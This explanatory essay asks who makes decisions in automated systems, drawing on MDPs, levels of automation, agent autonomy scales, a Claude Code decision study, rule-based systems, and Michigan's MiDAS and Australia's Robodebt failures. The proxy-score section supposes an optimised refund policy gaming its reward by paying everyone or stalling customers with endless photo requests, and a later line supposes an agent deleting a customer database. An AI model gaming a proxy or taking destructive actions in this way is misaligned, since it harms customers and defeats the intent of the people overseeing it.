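# Who decides in an AI system: hand-written policies, partial programs and open-ended search

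## From hand-written rules to a goal and a search

Automated decision-making means giving a machine choices that a person would otherwise make, such as when a furnace comes on, which way a warehouse robot turns, or whether a customer gets a refund. A programmer may have specified the choice months earlier, an algorithm may have found it by comparing alternatives, or a person may make it while the machine waits. Most working systems combine these methods, and the people who build, buy or regulate those systems have to decide which method to use for each choice.

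A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can be in. In a *hand-written policy*, a person fixed every decision in code or rules before the system ran. The alternative is to give the system a *goal*, which states what to achieve but not how. The AI textbook at artint.info gives the example of a robot whose goal is to get coffee and which receives no detailed instructions. Working out the rest takes *search*, which is any process that compares candidate actions, plans or policies by a score and keeps the best it finds. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead is searching, and so is a robot that learns to walk by trial and error over a few thousand attempts.

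*The Model-based Approach to Autonomous Behavior* (Geffner, 2010) distinguishes three ways to determine a machine's next action. A programmer can solve the problem and write the solution as a program. A learning algorithm can induce the controller from the machine's own experience or a teacher's. A planner can derive the controller from a model that describes the actions, sensors and goals. Learning and planning both count as search.

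Geffner criticized all three approaches, and two of his criticisms still hold. Hand-written controllers are often brittle because programmers can't anticipate every contingency, and solving a model is intractable in the worst case, even with complete information and predictable actions. He also found learning methods limited in scope, but by 2018 he credited them with reaching world-class play in chess and Go through self-play alone.

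### Planners, expert systems and Brooks's robots

Robot builders began with goals. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that until the mid-1980s most AI researchers split a mobile robot's control into sensing, planning and execution. The sensing part built a model of the world, the planner used it to plan how to reach a goal, and the execution part carried out the plan. Planning was slow enough that the world could change before the plan was ready. If a step went wrong, the robot still ran the remaining steps, even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop.

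*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes how the hand-written AI programs of the early decades tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen. One response was the expert system, which covered a subject narrow enough for a person to write down all the knowledge it needed. Rodney Brooks at MIT also wrote his robots' decisions by hand, but in layers. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) starts with a layer that only kept the robot from touching things, which Brooks debugged and never altered again. The next layer made the robot wander, and another sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. Each layer was a network of small finite-state machines (devices with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them). A higher layer could override the signals of a lower one, but if it produced nothing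 in time, the lower one carried on.

Robots of this kind moved around the laboratory while the planning robots were still computing, but the tasks they could do were limited. The most ambitious, Herbert, was designed to fetch soda cans from offices, but Gat found no record of it ever completing the whole task without a mistake. Two later layered robots, Tooth and Rocky III, were very reliable, but giving them a different task meant rewriting the control program. By 1991 at least three groups had arrived at much the same compromise between rules and goals, with fast hand-written behaviours at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and a sequencer in between.

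### A refund desk in four versions

For example, the refund desk at an online crockery shop has to decide whether a damage claim is valid, what evidence to ask for, how much to pay and when to call a person. To keep the example small, we assume the file on each claim holds five yes-or-no facts: whether the purchase is less than 30 days old, whether there is a photo of the damage, whether the customer has made another claim in the past year, whether the order cost under $50, and whether the item is still usable. That makes 2⁵ = 32 possible files. For any of them, the desk can pay in full, pay half, ask for a photo, refuse, or call a person.

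With rules only, the manager writes five rules and the software applies the first that fits. In order, the rules are to refuse if the purchase is too old, ask for a photo if there is none, call a person if there was an earlier claim or the order was $50 or more, pay half if the item is still usable, and pay in full otherwise. These rules cover all 32 files, so they make a complete hand-written policy. The manager may not have noticed that only two of the 32 files lead to a payment without a person's involvement, or that an honest customer who is slow to send a photo can miss the thirty-day limit and be refused.

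In a *partial program*, the manager fixes some decisions and marks others as open. Suppose she keeps the rule that refuses old purchases and sends every recent order of $50 or more to a person. That leaves eight files, all for recent orders under $50. For each, she allows three actions (pay in full, pay half, or ask for a photo) without specifying which to take. Each of the eight is a *choice point*, where the program allows several continuations and search or learning picks one.

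The goal-only desk has no rules about claims. The manager states a goal, such as keeping honest customers satisfied at the lowest cost, and the desk can take any action on any claim. Today she would probably give that goal to a language model with access to the order database and the payment system. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe this arrangement, in which people supply an end goal and some constraints, and the system develops the means. They compare it to a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn.

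In the version with approval, any of these kinds of software prepares the claim, but the shop pays nothing until a clerk has reviewed the file and agreed.

The hand-written rules permit exactly one policy, the partial program permits 3⁸ = 6,561, and the bare goal permits 5³², or about 2 × 10²². A programmer can choose any point along this range, and Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, designed a notation for doing so called hierarchical abstract machines. Human approval is independent of the number of permitted policies, since a clerk can approve payments from a desk whether it has one permitted policy or 10²².

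### States, actions and rewards

Something has to rank all those policies, and the usual mathematical setting for that is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The definition in artint.info's *12.5 Decision Processes* has these parts:

- *S*, a set of states of the world, and *A*, a set of actions.
- *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that the world moves to state *s′* when the system takes action *a* in state *s*.
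- *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward, a number for the expected immediate payoff of taking *a* in *s*.

A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, determines how much future rewards count. A sequence of rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, … is worth *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, so at γ = 0.8 a reward one step away counts 80% as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

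A policy is then a function π from states to actions. Its value from state *s* is the reward it collects at once plus the discounted value of wherever it lands:

*V*^π(*s*) = *R*(*s*, π(*s*)) + γ Σ_*s′* *P*(*s′* | *s*, π(*s*)) *V*^π(*s′*)

An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

The textbook gives the example of Sam, who each weekend is either healthy or sick and can either party or relax. When Sam is healthy, the reward is 10 for partying and 7 for relaxing. When he is sick, it is 2 for partying and 0 for relaxing. But a healthy Sam has a 30% chance of falling sick if he parties and 5% if he relaxes, while a sick Sam has a 50% chance of recovering if he relaxes and only 10% if he parties. There are four possible policies. An algorithm called value iteration finds the best one by starting with a value of zero for every state and improving these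 estimates in repeated passes. The first pass counts only the immediate reward, so partying is better in both states. On the second pass, with a discount factor γ = 0.8, relaxing when sick has a value of 4.8 and partying when sick 4.24. The values settle at 35.71 for being healthy and 23.81 for being sick, and the optimal policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick.

The system derived the rule "rest when you are ill" from the rewards and the discount factor γ, without anyone writing it in. Different values would have produced a different rule. At γ = 0, the best policy is to party every weekend, sick or not. So whoever sets the rewards and the discount has a large say in the policy.

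Value iteration also does not have to list the policies. The textbook's other example, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid with four moves, has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, roughly 10⁶⁰, but each pass of the algorithm looks at only 100 states and four actions in each. The algorithm becomes impractical when the number of states grows too large. Each yes-or-no fact added to the refund file doubles the number of states, so thirty facts produce over a billion. The manager cannot make a separate decision for that many files either, so her rules have to treat large groups of claims alike.

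In the refund desk example, each state is a file, except for one extra state that represents a closed claim. The transition probabilities *P* include the chance that a photo arrives before the thirty days run out. The desk never observes whether the plate really broke in the post, so this is strictly a *partially observable* MDP, and its policy can depend only on the information the desk has collected.

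*R* is harder because the manager wants honest customers paid and false claims refused at a bearable cost, but no field in the database records honesty. She has to build the reward from things the shop can count, such as dollars paid out, minutes of staff time and the star rating a customer leaves afterwards. This reward is a *proxy score*, the measurable quantity that the search maximises in place of what people want. If star ratings weigh heavily in it, paying everyone may score best. If dollars paid out weigh heavily, the search may produce a policy that keeps asking for one more photo until customers give up.

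### Who decides, and when

Definitions of autonomy differ, which makes it hard to place automated systems on a single line from "human" to "autonomous", as people often do. In lecture notes from UMBC, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Chai and Railton define autonomy as the capacity to act more or less independently, without outside control or intervention. By the lecture notes' definition, which concerns independence from the designer, the rules-only refund desk has no autonomy because it follows decisions its designer made in advance. Chai and Railton's definition concerns independence from anyone who might intervene now, so the desk has a fair amount of autonomy, since it may run for years with nobody touching most of its claims. It would still do badly on the other capacities they list,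 such as planning and learning.

So who decides is a separate question from when. On timing, artint.info's *1.4 Designing Agents* distinguishes the computation that goes into designing a system, the computation the system does before it has to act (such as learning), and the computation it does between observing and acting. The first two finish before the system goes into use and together make up *design time*. *Run time* is while the system is acting. Engineers may work hard at design time to make a thermostat switch at exactly the right temperatures, but at run time it has almost nothing to compute. Goals can be set at either time. The delivery robot in artint.info's *2.3 Designing Agents* has standing goals, such as not damaging things, and also receives delivery orders while it works.

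With the two questions apart, the refund desk's possibilities look like this.

| | At design time | At run time |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Manager writes the refund rules | Clerk approves or rejects a payment |
| A search decides | Training sets a network's weights | Planner compares options for the claim at hand |

Both entries in the top row are human decisions, and the same person may make both, but the work is different. The manager who writes the rule "if there is no photo, ask for one" settles thousands of claims the same way, without seeing them. The clerk settles one claim while looking at its photo, and may settle a similar one differently later.

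Like the manager's rules, a trained network is settled before it handles a claim. Geffner's 2018 paper describes such a network as a function with a fixed structure and a large number of adjustable parameters, its *weights*. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces a measure of error. If the shop trains a network on its old claims, with the clerks' past decisions as the right answers, the score is agreement with the clerks and the search is over possible settings of the weights. The search ends when training does. After that, a file goes in and an action comes out, much as with the five rules. *Agents That Plan*, a textbook chapter at O'Reilly, treats both as simple reactive agents, whose actions are selected for them by designers, learning or evolution. The practical difference is that anybody can read the manager's five lines, while Geffner calls the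 products of learning "black boxes".

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a common form of run-time search for robots. The software fits a model of how the world responds to actions. When it has to act, it uses the model to estimate the expected return of each candidate plan and executes the first action of the best one. A refund desk built this way would compare "pay now" with "ask for a photo, then decide" for each customer. No stored rule would link a file to an action, though people would still have chosen the score and the list of actions.

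A single desk can use all four boxes of the table at once. Suppose the manager's rules exclude claims for old purchases, a trained network estimates which of the remaining claims are false, a planner uses those estimates to choose between paying and asking for evidence, and a clerk approves each payment. The clerk sees only the claims that the desk proposes to pay, so she never sees the ones it wrongly refused, even though she appears to be in charge.

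## Listing a system's decisions and who makes them

The clerk at the refund desk approves every payment but sees none of the refusals, so she controls only some of the desk's decisions. Engineers have tried to describe this kind of divided control since the 1970s, usually by assigning the whole system a level of automation. The levels are a useful vocabulary, but finding out who made the decision that went wrong requires listing the decisions one at a time.

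### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator and a computer could work together to control underwater vehicles and their robot arms. An operator might guide the arm to a nut by hand, for example, and leave the computer to unscrew it. The popular view at the time was that a system was either automated or it wasn't, and according to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two researchers proposed their levels to counter it. The version that people usually cite has ten:

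1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything, acts, and ignores the person.

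At level 4, the refund desk would display "pay half" and leave the clerk to make the payment herself. At level 5, she clicks a button and the desk pays. At level 6, the payment goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it, so every payment goes out when she is off sick. From level 7 up, she has no say beforehand, and the levels differ only in how much she hears afterwards.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no help in choosing a level, although Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, did try to give that help. They divided a system's work into four functions, each of which can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. At the refund desk, the four would look like this:

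- Information acquisition: fetching the order record and the photo.
- Information analysis: estimating whether the claim is false.
- Decision and action selection: choosing whether to pay.
- Action implementation: sending the money.

A designer should choose the level of automation for each function mainly by its effect on how well people perform, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a bad decision. Human performance comes first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a clerk who used to judge photos of broken plates now has to judge the desk's suggestions about them.

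The four functions improve on a single level but are still coarse. At the refund desk, "decision and action selection" includes whether to refuse an old purchase, whether to ask for a photo and how much to pay. A different person or program could make each of these choices.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects, more basically, that a one-dimensional scale can only represent cases where more automation means less human control. The paper instead treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and advises designers to aim for high levels of both. For instance, a refund desk would have a lot of both if it paid small claims automatically while a manager set a daily limit, saw each payment and could reverse it. A clerk who types in every payment by hand and must follow a fixed rule book has little of either.

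Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow automation researcher Kaber, agreed with him that the existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. A system's level is therefore better evidence of what its designer intended than of what its operators do.

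### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a newer, five-level scale for AI agents, which they define as software systems that contain one or more AI models and act in an environment. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, so the levels describe what is left for the user to do.

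| Level and user's role | Who plans and does the work | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user, with help from the agent on request | Run the whole job; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over at any point |
| 3. Consultant | Mostly the agent, which asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
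| 4. Approver | The agent, until it gets stuck or needs permission | Choose in advance which actions need approval, approve or reject them, supply passwords |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Read the activity logs and use the emergency off switch |

As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the programming agent Devin at level 4. Their examples of level 5 were research systems, such as The AI Scientist.

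To show how the levels differ, they took one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. At level 1 the user decides to start with a web search, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, keeping the data analysis for herself. The agent consults her at both levels 3 and 4, but at level 3 it might ask what she wants from the report, while at level 4 it has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks her to confirm. If she says no, it offers other formats. At level 5 she receives a finished report.

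Only the user's role changed, so the example supports their main claim that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy need not increase with capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

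Reading an agent's code is an easy first step in establishing its level, but the code doesn't show how the agent and its user interact in practice. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its score reaches a chosen threshold, the agent is at level 5. If not, a standby user gives the kind of help that belongs to level 4, such as approvals, then the kind that belongs to level 3, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

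This test doesn't quite measure what the scale defines, because the result depends on the agent's capability, which the definition was supposed to leave out. Suppose a developer builds an agent to work alone, but it fails too many tasks unless somebody advises it. The test would put it at level 3. With easier tasks, the same agent would come out at level 5, though nobody has changed its design.

Users may not know which role they have, either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own part was, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A developer can call the user an approver, but if the user doesn't know whether the agent is waiting for her, an outsider can learn little from that label about who is making the decisions.

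### One level for a whole system

A system can make one decision automatically and leave the next to a person, so a single level of automation for the whole system may hide what a reviewer most needs to know. Parasuraman and his co-authors recognized this in 2000 and allowed each function its own level. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software that people and computers use together to explore data, includes an example. Dupo, a tool for adapting charts to different screens, has a simplified module that recommends only one next step, so that module is at a different level from the rest of the tool.

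People who assess risk still like to use a single level because it fits in a form. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a tool for sorting an organisation's AI agents into three risk tiers. The assessor picks one of the five user roles for the whole agent. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, how many people a mistake could affect and whether anyone can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier.

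That last rule partly makes up for what a single level would hide. A level 2 agent that can carry out financial transactions on its own authority still goes in the top tier. Levels 3 and 4 affect the tier only in borderline cases between low and medium.

But the twelve scores also apply to the agent as a whole. One of them rates human supervision, from 1 if a person must be involved in every action to 3 if the agent operates with no real-time oversight. The refund desk should get a 1 for payments and a 3 for refusals. A careful assessor would enter 3, and the desk would land in the top tier. That seems reasonable, but the manager might well respond by adding a second check to payments, which a person already checks, instead of adding one to refusals.

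A single level works better as an upper limit. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A buyer would then know that no decision exceeds that level, without needing to know the level of each one. They also warn against overstating the difference between levels, because a level 4 agent that can earn money after a simple approval from its user poses much the same risk as a level 5 agent that earns money on its own.

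The objection is right about diagnosis, because a level can't show which part of an agent to fix. It can still help an organisation decide which of its fifty agents to examine first, or set a limit on all of them.

### Counting decisions in coding sessions

The direct method is to list a system's decisions and record who or what made each one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies this method to about 400,000 sessions that around 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

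Anthropic used a classifier, an AI model that sorts text into categories, to list all the meaningful decisions in each session. The classifier separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. From this, Anthropic had the user's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions for every session.

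On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, an accountant might decide that she wants a script to reconcile two ledgers and that it is finished when the totals match, while Claude picks the programming language and writes the code. Measuring who makes decisions is different from counting how often users approve actions automatically, because a person can approve a command they didn't choose.

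Anthropic also counted Claude's actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A typical session had about four turns, each made up of a user's prompt and whatever Claude did before the next one. Claude took around 10 actions a turn on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight a turn in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

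The first group is defined by execution and the second by planning, and many sessions belong to neither, so those two figures are not the ends of one scale. They also don't show that handing over the planning causes longer runs, since some types of job may lead to both.

The results on expertise also suggest that a long run doesn't necessarily mean the user has given up control. The classifier rated each user's expertise at the task, partly by how precisely they framed their instructions. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. By the study's strictest measure, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. These results fit the argument in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a system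 can combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control, although actions per prompt measure only the automation.

The 70% and 20% figures depend on a model's reading of the transcripts, which Anthropic acknowledges is hard to validate. Sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the right answers. The company reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. It also compared the classifications with automatic usage records. For example, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. This is good evidence about the type of work but much weaker evidence about attribution, because a usage record can show that a file changed without showing whose idea it was.

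The study also covers only one product, made by the company that ran the study, and excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Users probably make a smaller share of the decisions there, because nobody is typing prompts along the way. Finally, the share of decisions a user makes doesn't measure how important those decisions are. Claude could make the decision that deletes the customer database in a session where the user made 70% of the planning decisions.

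### The refund desk, one decision at a time

The refund desk makes only a few kinds of decision, so its manager doesn't need a classifier. For her purposes, a decision is any point where the desk could have acted differently and changed the customer's result. She can find the design-time decisions in the rules, settings and training data, and the run-time decisions by following some closed claims, including refusals, through the records.

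Suppose the desk uses the rule, the network, the planner and the clerk together. Her list might look like this.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | When | Who can change the result for one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a purchase that is too old | Manager, by writing a rule | Design time | Nobody |
| How to recognise a false claim | Training, using clerks' past decisions | Design time | Nobody |
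| How likely a claim must be to be false before the desk refuses it | Software supplier, through a default setting | Design time | Nobody |
| What counts as a good result for the planner | Manager, by choosing the score | Design time | Nobody |
| Pay now or ask for more evidence | Planner | Run time | Clerk, if the planner proposes to pay |
| Send the money | Clerk | Run time | Clerk |

The decision in the third row is the kind people notice only when they write a list. The network produces a probability, so somebody had to choose the probability at which the desk refuses a claim. If the supplier set it at 80% and the manager never opened the settings page, the supplier has been deciding which of her customers to turn away.

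The list also shows why the desk has no single level of automation. Sending the money is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A refusal is at level 8 if the manager can look it up afterwards, and closer to level 10 if the desk keeps no record. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the clerk is an approver for payments but isn't even an observer for refusals unless someone gives her access to the logs.

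The last row needs checking against what the clerk actually does. If she would approve any payment that appeared on her screen, the planner is effectively making that decision too, even if she is listed as making it.

The decisions would be harder to list if a language model ran the desk and was given only a goal. The model might take different steps on each claim, so the manager couldn't fill in the table from the code. She would have to work from records of what happened, as Anthropic did, and start again when the model changed.

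The list is more useful if it also shows how often each decision comes up. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims in a month, the date rule refuses 200 and the network refuses 100, while the planner asks for more evidence on 300 and proposes to pay the other 400. The clerk reviews 400 claims, or 40% of the total, but none of the 300 refusals. If the shop wants her to catch honest customers whom the desk has turned away, it has to send her some of the refusals.

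## Writing every decision in advance

The manager of the refund desk could write down every decision herself instead of using the network and the planner. She would then enter "manager, at design time" in almost every row of her list. Engineers and government agencies have long run robots, computer orders and benefit payments this way, and most of their notations are variations on a list of rules.

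### Rules in order of priority

A condition-action rule pairs a condition with an action to take when the condition is true. Several conditions can be true at once, so the rules need an order. Nils Nilsson at Stanford proposed an ordered list of rules for robots in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994). The program scans the list from the top and carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. It keeps scanning while it acts, so the action changes as soon as a different rule becomes the first with a true condition.

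In Nilsson's scheme, the top rule's condition is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. Each lower rule's action should bring about a condition higher in the list. If someone bumps the robot and undoes some of its progress, a lower rule takes over. If a lucky accident brings it closer to the goal, it skips the steps it no longer needs. The planning robots of the 1980s ran their remaining steps regardless of such changes.

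The refund desk can use the same top-down scan. Suppose the manager expands her five rules to seven and adds a sixth yes-or-no fact to the file: whether the desk asked for a photo more than a week ago. There are now 2⁶ = 64 possible files.

| Rule | If | Then | Files it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The purchase is 30 days old or more | Refuse | 32 |
| 2 | There is no photo, and the desk asked for one over a week ago | Call a person | 8 |
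| 3 | There is no photo | Ask for one | 8 |
| 4 | The order cost $50 or more | Call a person | 8 |
| 5 | The customer made another claim in the past year | Call a person | 4 |
| 6 | The item is still usable | Pay half | 2 |
| 7 | None of the above | Pay in full | 2 |

The first claim is for a $35 teapot, bought 12 days ago, which arrived in pieces. The customer has sent a photo and has never claimed before. Rules 1 to 6 don't apply, so she gets full payment under rule 7.

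The second claim is for a $40 gravy boat that a man bought on 20 November as a Christmas present for his sister. She opens the box on 25 December and finds the gravy boat in two pieces, and he sends a photo that evening. The purchase is 35 days old, so rule 1 refuses the claim. The manager wrote rule 1 to stop customers claiming for plates they had broken themselves after weeks of use. She didn't think of presents, and the file has no field to record that the box stayed sealed until Christmas.

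### State machines and behaviour trees

The manager had to add the fact about the week-old photo request because a rule list has no memory. A finite-state machine, which Brooks used for his robots' layers, stores that memory as its current state. A claim could be "new", "waiting for a photo", "with a clerk" or "closed", and an event such as the arrival of a photo would move it from one state to another. The manager then has to decide what each event does in each state. With four states and five kinds of event, she has up to 20 combinations, including a photo that arrives after the claim is closed.

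A *behaviour tree* has actions and conditions at the ends of its branches and control nodes above them. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) describes how the tree continuously "ticks", with each node returning running, success or failure. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) lists four basic kinds of control node, including sequences and selectors. A *sequence* runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A *selector* tries its branches in order until one succeeds, much like the manager's priority list.

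In a refund tree, the branch that asks for a photo would return "running" while the customer looked for her camera. At every tick the desk would also recheck the date rule, which has higher priority, and on day 30 it would stop waiting and refuse her. Here the tree's quick reaction to changes hurts the customer.

Anything a programmer can build with one of these notations, she can also build with the other. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) explains how to make a tree act as a state machine, by storing the current state in a separate variable, and how to do the reverse. The survey also compares state transitions to GOTO, an instruction that jumps to another part of the program and that high-level languages have abandoned.

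*Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) tests both notations on the same task, in which a robot has to move around and handle objects. The paper runs the comparison in simulation and validates it on a real robot. The robot behaved the same with either notation, but the tree became easier to maintain than the state machine as the task grew more complex, so the choice of notation matters mostly to whoever has to change the policy later.

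### Checking every case

With a complete hand-written policy, the same file always produces the same action. If the gravy-boat customer complains, the manager can trace the refusal to rule 1 and rewrite that rule. She can also print all 64 files with their outcomes on a couple of sheets and read every one. Half end in refusal because of the date alone, which might make her reconsider rule 1, although she can't tell from the list how many customers each file represents.

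With 20 yes-or-no conditions instead of six, there would be 1,048,576 files. At ten seconds per file, the manager would need about 364 eight-hour days to read them. A computer can check a million files quickly if she can state the question precisely, such as whether the desk ever pays for an order of $50 or more without calling a person. It can't determine whether half the price is a fair payment in each case. With 40 conditions there are over a trillion files, and checking each one becomes slow even for a computer.

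Even a complete check would have missed the Christmas present. The printout covers every combination of the facts in the file, but the file doesn't record whether the item was a present.

### Gaps, conflicts and upkeep

The Christmas present is a missing case. In some rule sets, no rule applies to a missing case, so the software stops or does nothing. The manager avoided that by ending her list with a rule for everything else. But when a list always gives an answer, people may not notice that nobody thought about the case.

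Rules can also conflict. Of the 64 files, 16 are for old purchases that cost $50 or more, which rule 1 would refuse and rule 4 would send to a person. The manager put rule 1 first, so these files are refused. She may have made that decision without noticing. Other systems resolve conflicts differently. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, several expert designers wrote the rules for SID, a program that generated 93% of the logic gates in the processor of the VAX 9000 computer. Some of the rules contradicted each other, and SID used general settings for speed and area to choose between them.

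Updating the rules creates new gaps and conflicts. Suppose the shop starts a loyalty club and wants its members paid in full. If the manager adds that rule at the bottom of the list, it never applies, because rule 7 covers every case that reaches it. If she adds it at the top, the desk will pay a member for a $500 dinner service without seeing a photo. To find the right place for one new rule, she has to reread the other seven.

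Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX computers to order, and the parts in every order had to work together. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes the expert system R1, also known as XCON, which checked a customer's order, worked out what to add or substitute, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. A typical VAX system had about 90 components. R1 had enough knowledge that at each step it "simply recognizes what to do", so it needed little search. DEC's manufacturing organisation had used it regularly since January 1980.

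Ninety components form 4,005 pairs, and adding one more component creates another 90. Most pairs probably need no rule, but whenever the product range changes, somebody has to work out which ones do. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. If that accuracy applied to all of them, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders were wrong. The notes put DEC's estimated savings at $25 million a year, but they also mention the expensive rewriting needed to restore the system's operation.

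A program that gets 95% of its orders right can be worth using. A wrong rule is more dangerous, because the software repeats the mistake for everyone the rule covers. Two governments made that kind of mistake with people's incomes.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let MiDAS make many of the fraud findings without staff involvement.

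One of its methods averaged wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no wages for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in every week, so she appears to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed using averages to establish that somebody had worked in a given week.

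The state's first review covered 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the computer had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 of the cases it reviewed, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). People usually quote this figure, but the final review was larger. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for 62,784 cases in which the person had paid or faced a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

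| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators may have caught some of the computer's mistakes, but the cases they received may also have been different. Either way, 44% is a terrible result for findings that a person had looked at. The agency gave reasons for part of this second group in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then it had overturned 6,872 of the 14,454 cases it had reviewed, and 72% of those reversals involved averaged wages.

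Across the full final review, most of the people cleared of fraud had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to cheat. So the 85% is the share of fraud findings that the agency could not uphold, and many of those people did owe money. The review also points to a second bad decision besides averaging: letting a computer infer dishonesty from a mismatch in the records, when an honest mistake on a form can produce the same mismatch as a lie.

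The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state also spent $20 million to settle a class action, Bridge Michigan reported.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of averaging on a larger scale. The Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes two automatic steps. The system spread a benefit recipient's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights under review, then compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the averaged income was higher and the person appeared to have received too much benefit, the government set out to recover the excess.

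Averaging works for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits have casual, part-time or seasonal jobs, and the court said it should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials responsible that averages would be wrong for them. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It promised to refund all of the money it had recovered, and had repaid A$707.9 million by the time of the 2021 settlement. That settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New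 robodebt class action settlement*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, concluded that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. But the software did what its designers had asked. While the scheme was running, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined its business rules. Gizmodo Australia quotes the Ombudsman's finding that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. Checking the arithmetic could not show whether an average was a fair or lawful substitute for fortnightly earnings.

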